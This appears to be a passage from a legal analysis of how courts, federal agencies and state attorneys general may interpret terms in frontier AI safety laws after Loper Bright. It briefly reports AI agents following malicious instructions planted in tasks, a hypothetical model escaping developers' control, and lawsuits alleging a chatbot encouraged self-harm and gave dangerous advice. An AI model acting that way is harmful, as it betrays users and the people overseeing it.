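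If Congress put a federal agency in charge of reviewing developers' safety tests, a court would still decide for itself what "serious injury" means. But it would probably defer much more to the agency on whether particular test results show that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

### Respect for experience and expertise

An agency with no delegated power can still try to persuade a court. In *Chevron's Legacy*, Sohoni points to a passage where Roberts called an agency's interpretation "especially informative" to the extent that it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. She argues that a judge who relies on such views may conclude that the agency's reading is the best one, even if a newcomer would read the bare text differently. In practice, this may differ little from deference.

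In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a trial judge in a private lawsuit must interpret the statute independently and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect". The case concerned a 1991 statute that bans unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". A chiropractic practice sued over faxed advertisements, and while the case was under way the FCC announced that the phrase doesn't cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts had considered themselves bound by that announcement because another statute, the Hobbs Act, sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts.

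Courts disagree about how much weight an agency's reading deserves. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case, the Ninth Circuit began by asking whether the agency's reading deserved Skidmore weight. In a later dissent that Mulvey and Pepson quote, Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that the panel had "asked the wrong question" by not starting with the statute. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* reports that the Fifth Circuit, by contrast, has questioned whether Skidmore has any value left. According to SCOTUSblog, judges in the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits are divided over whether the test survives.

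The Supreme Court has recently used what SCOTUSblog calls "Shadow Skidmore". In the case about unfinished guns, it interpreted the statute first and only then noted that the firearms bureau had long read it the same way. *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (Mendelson, 2024) argues that the Court has also strengthened the part of Skidmore that counts against a change of position. Both trends hurt agencies that deal with AI, which have had no time to establish long-standing readings. They have to rely on their technical knowledge, or on having published their view soon after the law passed.

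### Major questions and nondelegation

An agency with apparently broad power can still lose under the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims authority of great economic or political significance, the court looks for "clear congressional authorization", and general words are usually not enough. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a statute that told the EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had based emission standards for power plants partly on shifting generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court accepted that shifting generation could be called a "system", but held that such a vague word did not authorize so large a change.

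Mendelson points out that the novelty of the agency's action mattered a great deal in that case. Novelty also mattered when the Court blocked a national eviction ban, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based on its power to prevent the spread of illness, and when it blocked a rule that large employers require COVID-19 vaccination or testing. Almost anything an agency does about frontier models will be new, so developers will often argue that novelty counts against the agency.

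In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Shaw reports that the government conceded at argument that the doctrine might have some role even in foreign affairs. That makes it harder for the government to treat AI rules as exempt from it merely because they concern national security.

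Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates part of its power. The Court has rarely enforced this requirement. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, by six votes to three, a program under which the FCC makes phone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income service. Congress had said what the money was for and whom it should help. If Congress told an agency to define "catastrophic risk" and gave it no guidance, a developer would have a serious nondelegation argument. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would probably be enough guidance.

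### How often agencies have won

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court decisions that engaged seriously with the *Loper Bright* framework in its first 14 months. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's interpretation, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
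|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier ruling from the Chevron years | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Found that Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Chose the best reading, using at least one Skidmore factor | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Chose the best reading without Skidmore | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Delegation makes the largest difference in an agency's favor. Without the 18 delegation cases, agencies won 36 of 73, or about half. Agencies won 8 of the 15 Skidmore cases, so Skidmore seems to make no difference, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent.

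Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies should argue that a disputed term is ambiguous, because agencies fare so badly when a court finds it clear. This advice seems to reverse cause and effect. A judge who is convinced that the agency is wrong will tend to call the statute clear, so that finding often results from the agency's weak case. It's also doubtful that courts need to find a statute ambiguous before they interpret it for themselves, an objection Ryan Mulvey makes in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026).

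An agency's chances in court depend heavily on the type of action under challenge. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months after that ruling, including 111 decisions by federal appeals courts and 121 by trial courts. When someone directly challenged a new rule, the court blocked it, struck it down or sent it back in 31 of 37 decisions (84 percent). But courts fully upheld 54 of 76 agency orders, such as permits and penalties (71 percent). Agencies won 63 percent of all civil cases.

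The figure for new rules is less alarming for agencies than it looks, because several of those decisions concerned the same few rules, including one on sex discrimination in schools that opponents challenged in many courts at once. Craig also thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Still, an agency's first rule defining an AI term would be a new rule, and new rules do worst in court.

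### Whether Loper Bright changed the outcomes

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the usual baseline, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71 percent overall, 77 percent when the court applied Chevron, and 56 percent when it applied Skidmore. The 57 percent in the newer study looks like a drop of 14 points from the overall rate and 20 points from the Chevron rate.

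People on both sides of the argument accept that drop. The Center for Progressive Reform, which published the 91-case study, describes a significant increase in judges second-guessing agencies in *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. Mulvey sees the same numbers as evidence that judges are doing their job, and argues that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

Others doubt that much has changed. Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax litigator whom Shaw quotes, said win rates were steady at around 60 percent. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, calls the decision mainly a statement of principle, since judges can weigh the same considerations under new names and know no more about technical subjects than before. The record of one technical agency, the Food and Drug Administration, supports him. *FDA After Loper Bright* reports that the agency often lost under Chevron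 because courts found its statute clear, and that it had generally won interpretive disputes in the decade before Chevron.

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) provides the broadest evidence. Stiglitz used language models trained on lawyers' annotations to sort about 500,000 published federal appellate decisions going back to 1875. He found no consistent link between how deferential the law was and how often agencies won. For example, agencies didn't win noticeably more often after *Chevron*. He suspects that judges with crowded dockets accept the agency's view in most routine cases under any doctrine, and find a way around the doctrine in the few cases they care about.

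Stiglitz also explains why win rates can mislead. If courts become more deferential, agencies may adopt bolder readings and lose just as often as before, even though the law has changed what they can do. The reverse may be happening now. An agency that writes only safe rules will win more of its cases, and its win rate leaves out the rules it never wrote. Shaw quotes a Treasury lawyer who says the department now explains its legal authority at the start of each rule, which might also prevent some losses.

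The two main studies also drew on different pools of cases. Barnett and Walker counted only appeals court decisions that cited Chevron, while the newer study covers fewer cases and has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. Agencies' win rates have probably fallen modestly, but the evidence can't show how much of the fall Loper Bright caused. For a lawyer arguing a single case, the difference between an 89 percent win rate with a delegation and about half without one is more useful than the overall average.

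### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal body that knows most about testing frontier models. The department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes guidance, but it can't make binding rules or impose penalties.

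Some of the center's work bears directly on the disputed terms. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models advised developers to consider how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. A court must answer a similar question to decide whether a model would "materially contribute" to an attack. The center also evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It reported that agents built on them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

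Skidmore weight normally goes to an agency that administers the statute, and the center administers none of the frontier AI laws. A California judge could treat the center's guidance on "marginal" risk much like a good technical handbook. Its test results could matter more. If the center found that a model gave expert-level help with a pathogen, and the judge admitted the report as evidence, the developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

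### The Commerce Department's export controls

The same department has much stronger powers over exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress let it restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Congress also exempted this work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 706, on which Loper Bright rests. A company therefore generally can't ask a court to set aside an export rule under that section because the bureau misread the statute. It can still bring a constitutional claim, or try to show that the bureau plainly exceeded its powers, which is much harder to win. A criminal defendant can also dispute what the rules mean.

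The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used the same threshold for AI models as the states, 10^26 operations in training. In September 2024 it proposed that developers report every three months on any training run above that threshold. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of unpublished models above it. The reporting proposal never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the export rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

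These abandoned texts could still come up in a state case. The 2024 proposal described training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Generating synthetic text isn't learning from data, so a developer in California could cite that description to support leaving the operations used to generate it out of the count. A court would probably give the description a little weight as evidence of how specialists used the word a year before SB 53, but it would give it no weight as an official reading, since the bureau was carrying out a different law and never finished the rule.

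If the bureau adopted a new definition of "frontier model" for export purposes, courts would rarely have the chance to replace it, but the definition would settle the term only for exports. Judges can still read a statute closely when the government applies a national security label. They could do so in the dispute over designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because each designation was made under a statute that allowed review.

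### The Federal Trade Commission

Fergusson and Villegas Bravo (2024) predicted in *It's Time for Courts to Tackle AI Harms with Product Liability* that *Loper Bright* would leave the AI powers of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uncertain. Some of the FTC's powers are less uncertain than others. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and expressly delegates to the commission the power to make rules that define such practices "with specificity". The FTC used that power in 2024 to ban fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones. The procedure is slow, and the FTC has not used it to define any frontier AI term.

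When the FTC relied on a vaguer section to ban most noncompete agreements, a federal judge in Pennsylvania declined to block the rule and another in Texas struck it down. The commission dropped its appeal in the Texas case in 2025. It would face at least as much legal trouble if it used the same section to regulate frontier models, and the major questions doctrine would add to that trouble.

The FTC has said more about AI through individual cases. In September 2024 it announced a group of actions against companies it accused of deceptive AI schemes, including Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed false reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set aside its order against Rytr and concluded that its complaint had not described a violation. It had also ordered seven companies in September 2025 to answer questions about companion chatbots, but those questions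 were not legal interpretations.

A court would give little weight to the FTC's informal view of how the act applies to AI tools, because the commission has held opposite views within 15 months. In December 2025 the president ordered the commission to write a policy statement on AI and state law, and a court would give that little weight too. The FTC would be in a stronger position against a developer that made a false public claim about the safety of its models. Courts have long experience with the word "deceptive", so the commission could win such a case on the word's ordinary meaning, without deference.

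### The Federal Communications Commission

The FCC has already interpreted an old word to cover AI. The 1991 statute at issue in *McLaughlin* also restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, shortly after a fake recording of President Biden's voice went to New Hampshire voters, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". Under *McLaughlin*, a judge in a private lawsuit does not have to follow that ruling. Most would reach the same result, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the everyday sense.

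The FCC's expertise can still help it in closer cases. Craig found several trial courts that agreed with the FCC that a cell phone user can be a "residential" subscriber, some of them after giving the agency's view Skidmore weight. According to the newsletter Recasting Regulations, the Second Circuit in *Verizon v. FCC* (2025) upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million for breaches of customer confidentiality after finding that Congress had delegated some discretion to the commission. Verizon had separately argued that the Constitution entitled it to a jury.

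None of this gives the FCC much authority over frontier models. The Communications Act defines an information service partly as a capability for "generating" information and making it available over telecommunications, which describes an online chatbot well. After the net neutrality ruling, the commission would have great difficulty arguing that a chatbot is a telecommunications service, and without that classification it has little direct power over the companies that build chatbots. If it announced its own definition of "frontier model", a court would probably ask whether the Act authorized it to do so, and might never decide how much weight the definition deserved.

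## What state agencies and attorneys general can do to shape the terms

No federal agency administers the state AI laws, so state officials have the most influence over what the terms in those laws mean. An agency that can make legislative rules can settle a term's meaning before anyone breaks the law, while officials who can only enforce the law have to persuade a judge of their reading.

This table ranks the officials' tools roughly by legal force.

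| Tool | Who can use it | Force in court |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | New York's AI office; California's Office of Emergency Services on one narrow point | Binds judges if it stays within the delegated power |
| Lawsuit that ends in a judgment | Attorneys general | The judge decides the meaning, and an appellate opinion binds lower courts |
| Agency penalty after a hearing | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency agency | Binds the company unless a court overturns it |
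| Consent judgment | An attorney general and a company that agrees to it | Binds only the parties |
| Formal opinion | Attorneys general, when a public official asks | Persuasive, sometimes strongly |
| Advisory or web guidance | Agencies and attorneys general | Usually slight |
| Friend-of-the-court brief | Agencies and attorneys general | Usually slight, but strong when a New York agency explains its own regulation |
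| Subpoena | Attorneys general | None on meaning, but it produces evidence |

### New York's AI office

New York's office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) gets its power to make rules from a clause published by the New York State Senate as *Rulemaking authority* (2026). The clause lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and says it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It does not mention definitions.

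Despite that silence, the office can probably define a word that the legislators left undefined. In a 2004 sales tax case involving General Electric Capital, New York's highest court said that an agency's rules may go beyond the text of a statute if they are consistent with its language and purposes. A rule defining "serious injury" to include lasting psychiatric illness would likely pass that test. A rule that lowered the casualty threshold from 50 people to 10, or the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, would contradict the statute and fail.

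A rule that put a number on "material", such as any yearly chance above 0.1 percent, would be harder to defend. A developer would cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the same court threw out a state health council's ban on smoking in many indoor public places. After legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a ban, the council had balanced health against business interests on its own, which the court thought was the legislature's job. A cutoff for "material" also involves a choice about how much risk the public should bear. The office could answer that the legislators settled the policy this time and left only one word open. A court would probably uphold the number if the office had gathered good technical evidence for it, though an office inside a financial regulator might have to work to show that it had the expertise.

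The legislators seem to have expected to make larger changes themselves. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the office to report each year, starting in 2028, on any updates it recommends. The legislators were also specific when they wanted the office to settle a question by regulation. For example, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and a developer can then comply by meeting the federal standard.

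The sentence about additional reporting could matter more than the power to implement. A court would probably let the office impose a requirement that the statute says it may "consider", because the sentence appears in a section on rulemaking and an office doesn't need a statute's permission just to consider something. A developer might still argue that permission to consider a requirement is not permission to impose it. If the office can impose requirements, it could make developers report near misses, such as a model that escapes their control but hurts nobody. Many near misses fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, so a reporting rule would give the office much of what a wider definition would.

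This power has limits. Governor Hochul said at a September news conference that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could probably require developers to publish whether they have a kill switch, but an order to build one would be a new safety duty, which is hard to describe as reporting or publication.

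The office's first public steps have been administrative and do not define any of the disputed terms. Hochul announced its deputy director in September, and the office opened a registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A regulation defining the terms would need a public comment period of at least 60 days, according to the New York State Register (2026), and the Department of Financial Services sometimes adds an earlier comment round. Orrick's *NYDFS files formal proposal to align stablecoin oversight with GENIUS Act* (2026) describes a stablecoin rule that the department previewed on June 9 and formally proposed on July 22. On that timetable, a definition previewed on January 1, 2027 could take effect in mid-April at the earliest, unless the office used the state's emergency procedure.

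Meanwhile, the office will interpret the act case by case. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it publishes a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. A listed company would find it awkward to argue later that it isn't a large frontier developer. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The penalty clause, like Illinois's, uses the phrase "large frontier model" without defining it. A court applying *Kurcsics* wouldn't have to defer to the office on what that phrase means. But it would generally accept the office's findings of fact, such as how many operations a training run took, if substantial evidence supported them.

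A valid rule would also restrict the attorney general. If DIGIT issued a rule that "serious injury" means physical injury only, the attorney general couldn't win a penalty by arguing for a wider meaning. The attorney general has no rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, although another statute, the Safe By Design Act, does grant that power in the version published by the New York State Senate. Even informal guidance from DIGIT could help a developer, since a judge might hesitate to punish a company for following the advice of the office that runs the program.

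### California's two agencies

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services one rulemaking power, which is to designate equivalent federal reporting standards. It has no general rulemaking clause like New York's. If the office issued a regulation defining "serious injury", a court would probably treat it as an interpretive rule and give it only the weight warranted under *Yamaha*.

Informal guidance carries an additional danger in California, where state law bars agencies from enforcing a general policy that interprets a statute without first putting it through public notice and comment. Lawyers call a policy that skips those steps an underground regulation, and it is void. *Alvarado v. Dart Container* (2018) concerned a factory that paid workers a $15 bonus for each weekend shift. The state labor agency's manual gave a formula for how such bonuses affect overtime pay. The California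 Supreme Court held that this formula was an underground regulation and gave it no deference, but adopted the same formula after interpreting the law itself.

A web page stating that "serious injury" always includes psychiatric harm could well be an underground regulation. If so, it would deserve even less weight than an ordinary interpretive rule, and the state would have to persuade the court by its reasoning. The office can avoid this problem by using notice and comment, which would also give its reading more weight under *Yamaha*.

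The office will still influence how developers use the terms day to day. It must ask on its reporting form why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and developers will learn from its follow-up questions which answers it accepts. Outsiders will learn less because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to Fisher Phillips, the office must publish yearly anonymized reports from January 2027. These may give the public its first evidence of how the office interprets "critical safety incident."

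The Department of Technology can only recommend changes. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would cover that model. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the vetoed SB 1047 describes amendments that would have let a state division itself update the definition of a "covered model". An early version of SB 53 also let the Attorney General update a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

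Litigants could still cite a recommendation in court. Suppose the department advised the legislature to start counting the operations used to generate synthetic training text. A developer would argue that the current definition must exclude those operations, since otherwise no change would be needed. The state could answer that the department only wanted to clarify the existing rule. A judge should give either argument little weight, because the department's opinion in 2027 is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2025.

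### Illinois's emergency agency

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security has more influence than its small daily penalties over disclosure statements suggest, because of how Illinois courts review decisions made after a hearing. In *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001), a courier company disputed a ruling that its drivers weren't independent contractors. The Illinois Supreme Court treated this as a mixed question, in which an agency applies a legal standard to particular facts. It said a court should overturn the agency's answer only if the court has a "definite and firm conviction" that the agency made a mistake.

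A court would probably review a finding that a company is a "large frontier developer" in much the same way, at least if the dispute was about the company's training runs or affiliates. A disagreement about what "large frontier model" means would be a question of law, which the court would decide for itself while giving the agency's view substantial weight.

If an Illinois agency puts its interpretations into general rules, it normally allows at least 45 days for public comment and then sends the rules to a joint committee of twelve state legislators, who can block them by a three-fifths vote. Rules that survive this review have the force of law. Illinois courts also favor interpretations that an agency adopted early and kept, so the agency has good reason to settle on its interpretation of the terms soon and apply it consistently.

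The agencies might also coordinate. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials who saw the same reports might classify similar events in the same way, though courts would not have to follow those classifications.

### Choosing a case and gathering evidence

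An attorney general's most useful power is choosing which case to bring first. If California's Attorney General wants courts to read "material risk" broadly, a good first defendant would be a developer that told the public its model posed no catastrophic risk, even though its own tests showed the model could help a novice make a nerve agent. A judge could rule for the state without deciding how small a material risk can be, but later courts would still start from that opinion. A developer that estimated the risk at 0.01 percent and published careful reasoning would be a poor first defendant.

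The Attorney General can also choose not to litigate a term. Because only that office can sue for SB 53's penalties, courts may then go years without interpreting the term, and developers would have to rely on the office's statements and their own lawyers' guesses.

EconoTimes reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on November 17 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also develop policy proposals, so the same lawyers may sue over a definition and suggest how to rewrite it. According to Spangler, James's office had already publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

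Attorneys general can use subpoenas to investigate before they sue. California judges generally enforce a subpoena if the office has authority to investigate the subject, the demand is reasonably definite, and the information is relevant. A judge who orders a developer to hand over its risk estimates isn't deciding that any of those risks is "material", but the documents may show how the company itself used such terms. If its engineers wrote "catastrophic risk" beside a 0.01 percent estimate, its lawyers would have trouble arguing later that no reasonable person would use the term that way.

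### Opinions, advisories and briefs

A formal opinion is an attorney general's written answer to a legal question from another public official. In California, legislators, state agencies and district attorneys can ask for one, but private developers can't. In *Freedom Newspapers v. Orange County Employees Retirement System* (1993), an open-meetings case, the California Supreme Court said these opinions don't bind courts but deserve great weight, partly because the court presumed that legislators knew of them. Illinois courts likewise give considerable weight to a well-reasoned opinion on a question they haven't decided.

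The presumption about legislators is weak for a new law because they have had little time to react. An opinion on SB 53 would also come from the office that sues under it, so a judge might suspect that the office wrote it to help with future cases. The opinion would be most persuasive if the office issued it before any dispute arose and if some of its conclusions made the office's own job harder.

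Legal advisories are less formal, and an attorney general can issue them without a request. In January 2025, California's Attorney General published two on how existing law applies to AI. One warned that false advertising about an AI system's accuracy, quality or usefulness may violate the UCL, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Such an advisory mostly restates the law, so it adds little to an argument about what a word means. It may matter more when a judge sets a penalty, because a company that ignored a public warning can't easily claim surprise.

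An attorney general can also file a brief in someone else's case. If an employee sued a developer for retaliation and the outcome depended on the meaning of "catastrophic risk", the Attorney General might file a brief to try to prevent an unhelpful precedent. California makes this easier in UCL appeals by requiring the parties to send their briefs to the Attorney General's office. The judge would still read the statute independently and might reject the Attorney General's view, as the California Supreme Court did in the rooftop solar case.

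### Settlements that define a term

Most state consumer cases settle. In a consent judgment, the company accepts terms, often without admitting fault, and a judge signs them. A company that breaks them can face contempt of court. The judge usually checks that the agreement is lawful and fair but doesn't decide whether its definitions match the statute.

A state attorney general can use a settlement to control how a company uses a technical term, as Texas's did in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarized patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. No court decided what a severe hallucination is, but the company agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would either disclose what the measure meant and how it had calculated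 it, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim.

California's Attorney General could use the same approach for "material risk". In a settlement, a developer might agree to treat any risk of a covered disaster above 0.1 percent a year as material and to publish its estimates. That number would bind only that developer, and another company could argue in court that the developer accepted it only to end a lawsuit. But other developers' lawyers would probably read the settlement and advise their clients to use the same number.

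### Borrowing SB 53 through the UCL

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) treats a business practice as "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, and a plaintiff can sue over it even if the other law gives no right to sue. The judge has to interpret that other law to decide the case, so a UCL suit could produce the first ruling on "catastrophic risk".

The California Supreme Court lets plaintiffs use the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to sue over violations of some laws they could not enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the underlying criminal law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it let customers base a claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under it. Under the court's test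 from *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct.

Under SB 53's penalty section, a civil penalty "described in this section" can be recovered in an action brought "only by the Attorney General". A developer would argue that "only" makes this the sole way to enforce the act. It could cite *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), in which customers sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), claiming that Target had wrongly charged them sales tax on takeaway coffee. The court held that the tax code's own procedures for deciding what is taxable barred their suit.

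The argument for borrowing seems stronger. The word "only" applies to one kind of penalty, not to other remedies. SB 53 also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, as does the RAISE Act in the text published by the New York State Senate. SB 53 has nothing like the tax code's detailed system for resolving disputes. California's legislators also know how to prevent borrowing, because they wrote in the state's consumer privacy act that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law, but they included no such sentence in SB 53.

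If courts allow borrowing, more people will be able to bring these terms before a judge:

- **The Attorney General** could seek a court order to stop a practice, as well as UCL penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.
- **District attorneys and some city attorneys** could do the same, which would end the Attorney General's control over which case comes first.
- **Private plaintiffs** could seek a court order or their money back, but only if the violation cost them money or property. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety statement might qualify. Someone who was merely alarmed by the statement would not.

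Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate UCL violation, so total penalties can exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million, even though it takes 400 violations at the full UCL rate to reach that amount. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

Borrowing would matter most for smaller developers, which have duties under SB 53 but fall outside its penalty section. A prosecutor could argue that the UCL makes those duties enforceable. The developer would answer that legislators chose to spare small companies, and that under *Cel-Tech* courts may not override a legislative decision to rule out a suit. A judge might reasonably order a small developer to file a missing incident report but hesitate to fine it.

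New York's nearest equivalent is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Some New York statutes explicitly tie their violations to section 63(12), including one that treats any violation as a deceptive practice and repeated violations as persistent illegality. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but courts have read "illegality" broadly enough that the attorney general probably doesn't need one. The act rules out private suits more plainly than SB 53 does.

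### What the states suing OpenAI want courts to decide

An attorney general can also sue over safety claims without using a frontier AI law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that OpenAI violated state consumer-protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They say the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

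The courts will have to decide whether "safe" is a factual claim. Consumer law generally allows vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible buyer relies on it. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is a general description of its aims. The states' argument is stronger for any statement that describes a particular protection or test result, because someone can check whether the statement is true.

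If "safe" is a factual claim, courts will have to decide how much danger makes it false. Suppose a chatbot with a billion weekly users gave life-threatening advice to one user in a million. Each user's risk would be tiny, but about 1,000 people a week would get that advice. A judge would have to choose between looking at the individual's risk and looking at the total harm. Reading "material risk" involves a similar choice between probability and magnitude. An Iowa consumer statute doesn't control the meaning of SB 53, but a judge in California or New York might find the reasoning useful when a developer has misleadingly described its catastrophic risk.

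Some of the states also ask for restrictions on developing self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. To grant that request, a judge would have to put words such as "self-improving" and "aligned" into an order without a legislative definition. Courts want orders to be specific because a company can face contempt for breaking one. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security program, because the order didn't identify any specific steps the laboratory had to take. That ruling doesn't bind state courts, but they would probably see the same problem in an order about alignment.

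The attorneys general can't expect much help from deference. Five of the nine states have ended it, and in the other four a position taken in a lawsuit would still be weak evidence of what a statute means. The nine courts could easily disagree. The cases may also settle before the courts rule. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety.

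### Making policy by lawsuit

OpenAI responded to the suits by saying it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That resembles a common objection to enforcement by lawsuit. An attorney general may first define a term in the complaint and then seek penalties for the company's past conduct. Rulemaking lets every company see a draft and object. In Colorado, for example, business groups told the attorney general in October that proposed AI rules left them too little time to comply and might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

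Federal judges have taken the objection seriously. In *Coinbase v. SEC* (2025), an appeals court told the Securities and Exchange Commission to explain better why it wouldn't write rules for cryptocurrency. Judge Stephanos Bibas, concurring, thought the commission's practice of suing crypto companies without clear rules raised constitutional concerns about fair notice.

The usual defense of attorneys general who interpret these terms through lawsuits is that they only propose a meaning and the court decides, so the state loses if its reading is wrong. Any court that interprets a statute for the first time applies its reading to past events, including in suits between private companies. The Supreme Court has also let federal agencies develop policy through individual cases since *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). Attorneys general mostly can't write rules under the frontier AI laws, so it would be odd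 to blame them for not doing so.

This reply works well for cases that reach judgment but badly for cases that settle, because no court decides them. How often companies settle will depend partly on the money at stake. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A developer that believed in its reading of "material risk" could afford to fight over a few violations. Fighting a consumer case with hundreds of thousands of alleged violations would be much harder, even if the state's reading of the law were weaker. The objection therefore has more force against suits under broad consumer statutes than against penalty suits under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

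## Challenges that a term is too vague, compels speech or is preempted

A developer that expects to lose a dispute over a term's meaning can instead argue that the Constitution bars the state from enforcing the law. It might claim that the term is too vague, that the law forces the company to speak, or that federal law preempts (displaces) the state law.

A constitutional challenge tends to reverse how the two sides read the term. In a penalty case, the Attorney General reads "material risk" broadly and the developer reads it narrowly. In a challenge to the statute itself, the developer lists trivial things the phrase might cover, and the state offers a narrow reading that any company could follow. Both have to be careful, because an opponent can quote that reading against them in a later case.

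### The vagueness test

A law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when people can't tell which fact it depends on, not when that fact is sometimes hard to prove. The 10^26 threshold for a frontier model easily passes this test. Engineers may disagree about whether a training run crossed it, but they know roughly what to count, and a court can use ordinary interpretation to decide whether doubtful items count.

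The Constitution requires more clarity in some kinds of law than in others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it against them, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court tolerates more vagueness in economic rules because a business can look up the law before it acts and can often ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal, and it is strictest with laws that might inhibit speech.

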